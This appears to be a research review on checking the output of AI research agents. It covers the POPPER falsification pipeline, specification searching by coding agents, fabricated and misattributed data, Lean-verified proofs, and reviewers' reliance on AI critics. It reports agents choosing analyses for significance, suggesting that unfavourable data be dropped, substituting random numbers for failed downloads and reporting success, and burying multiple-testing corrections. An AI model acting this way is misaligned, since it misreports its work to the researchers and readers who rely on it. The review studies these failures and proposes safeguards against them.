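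The paper also compares POPPER with nine computational biologists, who each worked on two of 18 interleukin-2 hypotheses. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to theirs, and it was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many tests. The gain in speed is much clearer than the similarity in accuracy, because a comparison with only nine true and nine false hypotheses could have detected only a very large difference in accuracy.

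### When the assumptions fail

POPPER's measured error rate depends on which model runs the tests, even though the mathematical bound is the same for all of them. With α set at 10%, POPPER passed 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses when it used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and 3% when it used OpenAI's o1. The bound holds only if the agents meet its assumptions, and the agents running on Haiku evidently did not.

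One assumption is that the implications are relevant, meaning that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every experiment must be true as well. In one false pass, the design agent proposed a reasonable test of whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in one type of white blood cell. The result was highly significant but didn't bear on interleukin-2. The relevance checker can't catch this kind of mistake because it checks only the design. It is also slightly more lenient than human raters, rating about 85% of designs as strongly relevant compared with their 77%.

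Correlations in real data cause a deeper problem. Two genes can be active in the same tissues without either regulating the other, so "ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2" doesn't imply "the two are uncorrelated". Shuffling the data removes these correlations, so POPPER's measured error rates don't include the mistake of inferring regulation from correlation. POPPER has so far only analysed existing databases, and Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that more analysis cannot replace an experiment designed to tell rival explanations apart.

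The p-values must also be valid given all the information the agents already have. Hiding the data from the design agent helps by preventing it from choosing a test because the result looks promising. But the proof also assumes that the model's training is independent of the data. Several of the databases are public and heavily studied, so the model's training data may include associations that other researchers found in them. Shuffling the data hides this problem too.

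Finally, the execution agent must not choose among analyses by their results. Suppose it runs five independent analyses per round and reports the smallest p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the average e-value is about 2 instead of 1. After three rounds the average product could be about 8.4, and with a threshold of 20 the same argument bounds the false-pass rate at 42% instead of 5%. Huang and colleagues found no sign of such selection in 128 logs of failed validations, but agents with more freedom do it routinely.

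### Agents that pick the analysis after seeing the results

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. The programme had no effect on any of them. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the subgroup and the details of the regression. If the agents had fixed their analysis in advance, about 5% of the results would have been significant (p ≤ .05). The actual shares were:

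| Agent | Datasets with a "significant" effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's finished programs on fresh data with no effects, and only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. Each analysis was therefore sound by itself, and the problem was that Luna had chosen it because of its result.

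The request for a compelling finding clearly encouraged this, and POPPER's execution agent has fewer choices because it receives a specific test. But even a fairly specific question leaves some choices open. When Luna analysed a dataset on fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage, it had to choose how to count employees and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. It picked a given option at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result.

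A critic that reads only the finished analysis has little chance of noticing that the agent selected it from several attempts. GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of Luna's minimum-wage analyses methodologically sound. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that human reviewers have the same difficulty. They gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents reached opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of their analyses passed an AI review, and 31 of the 40 that human experts examined passed by majority vote. To detect selection, a critic needs the record of everything the agent tried.

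The effect of assigned beliefs may already be disappearing. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao and colleagues used, but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) also found that a stated belief barely changed two agents' estimates, though it somewhat influenced their verdicts. A preference for significant results in either direction remains.

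People who use agents can also select for the results they want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that some staff testing product changes asked an agent whether *any* seven-day period showed a significant effect, and that in a number of sessions the agent suggested dropping unfavourable days. Fa and Culjak told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression and another to find none, using only defensible methods. Using the same health survey, the first got p = .0006 and the second got p = .855. POPPER's method converts the first p-value to an e-value of 20.4, which is enough on its own to pass at α = .05.

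### Correcting for selection

Many agents try to correct for the number of tests they ran, but the main result they report is rarely corrected. In the simulated trials, Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant findings somewhere in the report, but never returned the corrected p-value as the main result. The corrections were also arbitrary, because they depended on how many tests the agent happened to run. In repeated runs on the minimum-wage data with the treatment shuffled, Sol's number of tests ranged from 12 to 1,252.

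Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring the selection directly, which is possible because an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it found. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent afresh on each. They then compare how often the agent picks its original analysis in two groups of subsamples: those where that analysis looks at least as significant as before, and the rest.

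For the minimum-wage data, Luna's original p-value was .0252. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a p-value this low if there is no effect, *given that the agent chose to report this analysis*:

(.0252 × .126) / (.0252 × .126 + .9748 × .072) = .043

The result is still below .05, but only just, and the upper confidence limit for the corrected p-value is .052.

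In the simulated trials, this correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5%. On data from three real studies with an imaginary or shuffled treatment, it reduced the rate from 97% to 6%. The correction needs a lot of computing, with 640 extra agent runs per finding in the simulated trials. It also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. The method also requires the agent to repeat its original choice sometimes. In 19 of 99 simulated trials it never did, so Gunsilius and colleagues counted those findings as unproven.

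Preregistration, or fixing the analysis in advance, takes far less effort if the pipeline can enforce it. POPPER does part of this by designing each test before any agent sees the data. Preregistration works less well when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, because anyone can rerun the model and revise the analysis before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes committing to an analysis that will be run with a model that does not exist yet.

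### Invented and misplaced data

A p-value is also useless if the data behind it aren't real. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes earth-science agents that, when a download failed, generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like climate-model output. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses that found agents replacing missing results with synthetic data and reporting success.

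Purely random numbers would do limited damage in POPPER. They contain no effect, so they would mostly cause true hypotheses to fail. Invented data that imitate the expected pattern are much more dangerous, because they can produce an arbitrarily small p-value. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, a program now stops the run when it finds random numbers in place of model output, and a tool that can't reach its source must return an explicit failure. These rules don't depend on an agent's judgment, but they catch only the substitutions that the developers anticipated.

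Unsupported numbers in finished papers seem to be misattributed more often than invented. *Beyond fabrication* found that about four in five of them existed somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A p-value from the wrong run would count fully in the product that POPPER computes, so the pipeline should record which data and code produced each p-value.

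### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a proof doesn't depend on data. In a proof assistant such as Lean, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean* (2026) that the system relies on a small trusted core called the kernel, and that other programs can check the same proof independently. This check has no α to choose, and a complete but invalid proof can pass only if the checking software has a bug, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

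On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expects people to find more errors.

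A complete machine-checked proof of the first paper's result could not have relied on that sign error, because the checker would have rejected the step. So either the paper had no proof code, or its code didn't cover the faulty argument. The two dependent papers could have had code that passed the checker if it assumed the faulty construction instead of proving it. We can't tell from the error which of these happened, so the withdrawals are no evidence that a machine-checked result was wrong.

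Readers of a checked proof need to know what it assumes. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and other proofs that depend on it can still appear to work. Readers can easily find these gaps by searching the code or listing the assumptions a theorem uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* did this for the main files of ten results and found no "sorry" and no added axioms.

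It is harder to tell whether the formal theorem is the one the author meant to prove. Lean verifies the statement in the code, and noze points out that a person still has to judge whether this statement matches the conjecture in the title. Suppose a paper claims that all networks of a certain kind have some property, but a slip in the formal definition excludes every network. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it, even though the proof does not establish anything about the networks in the paper.

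A critic could help here because it would only have to examine the statement and its definitions, not the whole proof. It could test the definitions on simple examples with known answers, such as a network that should clearly meet them. But the critic's error rate would be unknown, like that of POPPER's relevance checker. If one in 20 formal statements failed to match the claim in the paper's title, a reader could be only about 95% sure that a checked proof established that claim, even if the proof checker never made a mistake.

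## How human reviewers respond to checked conclusions

Even when a proof is machine-checked, a person must still judge whether it proves the intended theorem, and a pipeline's other conclusions require much more judgment. Readers may judge a conclusion less well if they know that a critic has already tried to refute it. This concern depends on three premises: a visible adversarial check raises people's trust, people check a conclusion less carefully when they trust it, and the critic misses some errors that they would otherwise have caught.

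Even if all three are true, the critic could still be worth having, because it also removes errors that the reader would have missed. Suppose a reader working alone catches 60 of 100 false conclusions, the pipeline removes whatever the critic catches, and the remaining errors are no harder for the reader to find. If the critic catches 50, the reader needs to catch only 10 of the remaining 50 (20%) for the pair to match the reader alone. If the critic catches 20, the reader needs to catch 40 of the remaining 80 (50%). Readers can therefore become much less careful with the stronger critic before the pair does worse than the reader alone, but with the weaker critic, a drop in their detection rate from 60% to below 50% is enough.

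### Trust in checked output

People say that checking features make them trust an AI tool more. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), participants used a tool that could show its sources, double-check a claim and compare results, and they credited these features with raising their trust. One participant took the mere presence of such features as a sign that the tool was designed with reliability in mind. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. Some of this trust is reasonable, since passing a good test is evidence that code works, but it becomes a problem if it rises further than the check justifies.

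In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with CoSLR, a pipeline that drafts literature reviews and stops at several points for a person to approve its work. Participants rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a five-point scale, 22 people (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 chose 1 or 2. About a third were apparently willing to skip the reading that the approval steps are meant to prompt, though their answers may not match what they would do in practice. Nobody used a version of CoSLR without the approval steps, so we can't tell whether those steps raised or lowered trust.

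A source label alone can change how much people trust a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies, commenters received an average trust rating of 3.69 when a label named a human source, 2.93 when it named an AI and 2.83 when there was no label. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, so readers may also respond little to a note that only mentions an AI critic. However, "this conclusion survived an attack" is a stronger claim than a statement of authorship.

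The most relevant experiment is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of how people verify the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the last study, each participant judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong. They saw four answers with the usual log of steps and screenshots, and four in a new interface that also listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The marks were based on the agent's own log, so a requirement that the log wrongly reported as met still had a green tick.

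| | Usual log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught the same number of errors with either interface. The small gain in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people rejected when they saw only the usual log. These counts follow from the percentages and averages the paper reports.

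The change in confidence is more troubling. With the usual log, people were 1.4 points less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. There were only 11 missed errors in each condition, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence on them runs from almost nothing to a very large effect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks caused this rise, but they changed several other features at the same time. The ticks also recorded the agent's own claims, not attempts to disprove them. Still, the result fits the first premise, since people were surer of the errors they missed when the display looked more thorough.

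### Attention after another check

Research on factory and medical inspection offers better evidence about effort. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with the defects it had found marked in red. The robot made no mistakes for three quarters of the experiment, then missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

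Both groups uncovered almost the entire surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot looked at everything but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a pipeline that records how long a reviewer spends on a report, or whether the reviewer opens every file, could easily miss the same loss of attention.

The students' detection rate on the five defects was 84% when they worked alone and 66% when they followed the robot. To make up for that drop, a first check must catch about 53 of every 100 errors, because a person who then finds 66% of the other 47 brings the total to 84. The robot caught 95% of all defects, so the team caught far more than a student working alone. In *SoundnessBench*, however, models with the standard prompt rejected only 26% of flawed proposals. If human detection fell as much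 after a check by such a model, the pair would catch about 75 errors in 100, fewer than the 84 a person would catch alone.

People may not reduce their effort much after a poor checker if they know it is poor. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the second reviewer of a document spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reviewer, but not after a less reliable one. In another, telling people that their partner was very experienced did not change their detection rate when they could see that the partner found only 66% of the flaws. Readers of a pipeline's report rarely get this kind of feedback, because they see the objections a critic raised but usually not the errors it missed.

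Cymek also tested whether seeing the first person's findings affects the second person. Participants searched for rare targets in simulated mammograms, alone or in teams of two who worked one after the other. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent significantly less time searching and raised fewer false alarms. In both versions, the team found more targets than one person alone. Seeing earlier findings evidently reduces the second checker's effort, but with competent checkers the loss can be smaller than the benefit of a second look.

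### Errors the check leaves behind

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at the AI conference AAAI, which provided AI reviews alongside the human ones. Among committee members who answered the survey, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. But 46.6% also agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. These are opinions, not counts of errors, but they suggest that the AI review and the human reviewers missed different things. They also give little sign that committee members simply deferred to the AI.

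In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an automatic checker correctly passed 44 of 45 sound claims in data-driven articles but identified only 12 of 29 misleading ones. People who used the checker did slightly better, identifying 15 of the 29, but the study had no group that worked unaided, so we can't tell whether the checker helped or hindered them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) shows that whether people or AI are more accurate can depend on the case. An AI model searched the web to judge whether sentences written by a chatbot were accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The model's confidence was the share of its 50 sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the model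 was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time.

So the third premise was true of the cases where the AI was unsure, and false on average elsewhere. Jain and colleagues could identify those cases in advance because the model's confidence was fairly well calibrated. Sending them to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%, although the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the test sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. A research pipeline could divide the work this way if its critic's confidence were equally informative. Kaddour and colleagues' tests of adversarial reviewers suggest that it often isn't.

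### The case against an answer

In some experiments, an AI system argues with a person, which is closer to what a disconfirming agent does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. Each person recorded an answer and a confidence level, questioned either one AI advisor arguing for a randomly assigned side or two arguing for opposite sides, and then answered again.

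An advisor that argued against the person's first answer acted as a critic. In 83 sessions the person was wrong and the advisor right, and 62 of these (75%) ended with the right answer. In 140 sessions the person was right and the advisor wrong, and 71 of these (51%) ended with the wrong answer. People accepted correct objections more often than mistaken ones, so they weren't simply deferring, but the objections still spoiled more answers than they corrected. At those rates, objections would do more good than harm if over 40% of them were right, and here only 37% were.

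Debate between two advisors did better than a single advisor. Among people with mainstream views, debate corrected 36 wrong answers in 232 sessions, about the same rate as the single advisor's 35 in 227. But debate turned only 20 right answers wrong, compared with 52 for the single advisor. The second debater apparently helped by defending answers that were already right. People with sceptical views were also slightly more accurate after debate than after a single advisor, but that difference could be due to chance.

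Debate also produced better probabilities. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single advisor. A person who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Both groups were still overconfident, especially above 80%. This is one of the few results in which an adversarial procedure improved both readers' accuracy and the probabilities they gave. However, the 896 sessions came from only 68 people, and the comparison was with a one-sided advisor that was wrong half the time, not with a neutral summary of the evidence.

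A later experiment points the same way but less clearly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read short debates about unfamiliar technologies, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single advisor made no real difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But each question had only two possible answers, so the debate group started below chance, and even random second answers would have raised its score to 50%. A rough test comparing the two groups' final scores gives a p of about .24. Confidence was a useful guide after the debate, when accuracy was 61% for all answers and 74% for those with at least 75% confidence.

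In the study by Jain and colleagues, debate had no detectable effect on raters, whether the AI's own judgment was right or wrong. This may be because the raters could search the web themselves, so the debaters had little to tell them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises earlier experiments that fit this explanation, in which debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Jain and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that raters may have ignored the text because there was twice as much of it as in any other condition.

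Experts can also accept a mistaken objection. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* includes eight chest X-rays without disease that the AI system falsely marked "abnormal". Radiologists reading these images without AI called 51.4% of them abnormal. When they saw the false AI result, they called 80.5% to 86.0% abnormal, depending on how the experimenters presented it. An overactive critic could therefore make a human reviewer reject sound conclusions, whereas the usual worry is false reassurance.

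### AI devil's advocates in groups

Researchers have begun to put AI devil's advocates into human discussions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which each member held facts the others lacked, much like Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' pilot task. Some groups had no help. In the others, a language model that didn't know the best candidate sent messages either to the whole group or to each member privately. It summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate.

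Groups that received messages together shared significantly more information about the best candidate, and members who received private messages were less likely to repeat facts everyone already knew. Both habits help a group solve such a task. But the messages combined devil's advocacy with summaries and nudges, so the effect of the devil's advocacy alone is unknown. The facilitated groups also exchanged more messages agreeing on a choice, which helps only if the choice is right.

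An AI advocate may be most useful to people who already disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said the AI advocate made them feel less alone in dissenting, since "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Similarly, in the groups Greitemeyer and colleagues studied, an advocate worked well when combined with real disagreement. But participants in the 2025 study described the effect on decisions as subtle, and one preferred to decide without AI if the outcome would be the same, because that took less energy. It is also unclear whether an AI advocate leads people to bolster their original view, as Nemeth's assigned advocates did.

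Discussion with AI advocates on both sides had no clear benefit either. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read a debate and then discussed it with two language models, one assigned to each side. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. When people instead discussed the debate with one another, accuracy stayed at about 62%. A majority vote of people who had read the debate but not discussed it was about as accurate.

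### Judging before seeing the critique

A well-known remedy for overreliance is to make people think before the AI influences them. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which includes asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that these measures reduced overreliance, though such measures often reduce usability and satisfaction too. Later work has extended the idea. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. Jain and colleagues cite another study, in which a workflow with several transparent steps reduced blind trust but risked *underreliance*, or rejecting correct AI output.

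Recording an answer first is evidently not enough. Everyone in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did so, but a mistaken advisor still talked people out of half of their right answers. Bui's coding agents were better protected when, before reading any criticism, they recorded their confidence and the claims and checks behind their answer. Doing the same might help human reviewers, because they could compare the objection with their written reasons.

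For a pipeline, the simplest version is to hide the review record until the reader has made a first assessment. Cymek's results with blinded inspectors suggest that this would preserve effort, and it would also preserve some independence between reviewers, which a shared critique can destroy. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a conference paper from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, working separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four raters prove very little, but the narrower spread is what one would expect if the critique had anchored everyone to the same opinion. All four also found the task easier than a normal review, which may appeal to busy readers but is a little worrying.

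### Ways of reporting a critique

A pipeline can report its critic's work as a verdict, a list of objections or an error rate. A good format would help readers accept the critic when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this selective acceptance "appropriate reliance", and it resembles discrimination in a probability estimate.

Jain and colleagues compared formats most thoroughly, though their assistant was a fact-checker, not an adversarial critic. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed each group different parts of the assistant's output. The table covers eight of the groups and only the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from unaided raters.

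| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (better) | Worse |
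| All of these and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

**A verdict alone** gives the reader nothing to check. Its effect on overreliance was unclear in this study, but other research is less reassuring. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on judgments about tutoring. When they saw only an incorrect AI label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 76% of the time. Both rates partly reflect how hard the questions were, but people who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer of these mistakes.

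Raters were most persuaded when the AI gave a verdict with reasons, whether or not it was right. Raters who saw both were the most accurate when the AI was right but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites similar findings from 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. A polished report would probably have this effect if a critic had found no serious flaws in it and it included a paragraph on why each possible flaw is harmless.

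Showing raters the evidence without a verdict was the only format that significantly raised their overall accuracy on these sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A disconfirming agent using this format would show the contrary data, the failed test or the quoted passage and let the reader draw the conclusion. Majority votes by raters who saw the evidence, combined with the AI's confident answers, reached 91.3% accuracy, higher than people or the AI alone. After more practice, however, raters' unaided accuracy had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with confidence made them significantly worse. A format that helps novices may therefore be wrong for experienced reviewers.

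**Listing unresolved objections** is promising but nearly untested. The nearest equivalent is the list of requirements and assumptions in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface. In their second study, people caught 65% of wrong answers with an early version of that list, compared with 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. The two designs were tested on different questions, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process had seemed reasonable, and some participants praised the list for showing what the agent had failed to find. Yet the later version, with its rows of green ticks, raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors. Omitting resolved items might avoid this false reassurance, although reviewers could take a short list as a sign that the answer has no serious problems.

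Lumbroso proposes that every report list what the agent did not verify and state, for each important decision, what would have reversed it. Outsiders could then test these statements. For example, if a report says "we would have rejected this result if the effect had vanished without the largest hospital", a reader can remove that hospital and check. Lumbroso supports the proposal with illustrative cases but presents no controlled evidence that it helps readers catch more errors. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest also printing the best reply next to each objection, because people with mainstream views abandoned far fewer right answers when someone was defending those answers.

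In theory, the strongest argument is for reporting the critic's known miss rate, since a reader can't interpret a pass without it. But the rate is easy to misread. Suppose a critic passes 90% of true conclusions and misses 40% of false ones. If 30% of the pipeline's conclusions are true, 51% of those that pass are false, but if 70% are true, only 16% of those that pass are false. A reader told only the miss rate might easily take 40% as the chance that a passed conclusion is false, which would be wrong in both cases.

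*Is a score enough?*, a paper on AI severity scores in radiology, proposes giving the more useful figures with every score: how often a positive result is wrong, and how often a negative one is. For a critic, these would be the share of its objections that are to sound conclusions and the share of the conclusions it passes that are wrong. The proposal is sensible, but it isn't a test of how people respond. *First Impressions* cites research in which a model's stated accuracy affected how much laypeople trusted it, and in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust. But in Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw the verdict with its confidence score still relied too much on the verdict, even though the scores were fairly accurate and, on these sentences, never above 62%.

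### The missing experiment

No study seems to have compared how reviewers respond to the same conclusion with and without a record of adversarial review. The existing experiments change the evidence, the interface or the advice along with whether the conclusion appears checked, so they can't isolate how much the record itself reassures reviewers.

A suitable experiment would start with conclusions whose truth is known, perhaps from analyses with planted errors, and keep only those that a real critic had passed. The false ones would then be exactly the errors that a human reviewer still needs to catch. Every reviewer would see the same text, data and code, and chance would decide what else appeared:

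- no mention of a review
- a note that a second agent had read and summarised the work
- a note that an adversarial agent had looked for flaws and found no serious ones
- the full critique, with the proposer's replies
- only the objections that remained unresolved
- the note about the adversarial agent, with the share of its passes that had proved false

The second version controls for the impression that any extra work makes on reviewers. Reviewers would state a probability that the conclusion is true, decide whether to accept it, and identify any error they found. The experimenters would also record how long each reviewer spent and which files they opened, though the circuit-board study suggests that reviewers can lose attention without it showing in these records.

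Some rise in confidence would be justified. With the critic described above and a pipeline whose conclusions are true 30% of the time, a pass should raise a reviewer's probability from 30% to 49%. The experimenters would therefore need to tell all reviewers the 30% figure and use a set of conclusions in which 49% were true. Reviewers who saw the record should then give an average probability of about 49%, so an average of 70% would indicate overreliance. The experimenters could also apply Kaddour and colleagues' test for a uniform shift by comparing the rise in confidence on true conclusions with the rise on false ones.

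The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing interface studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of false conclusions that reviewers catch, it would need about 385 judgments of such conclusions in each condition, and more if each reviewer made several. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 such judgments for each interface.
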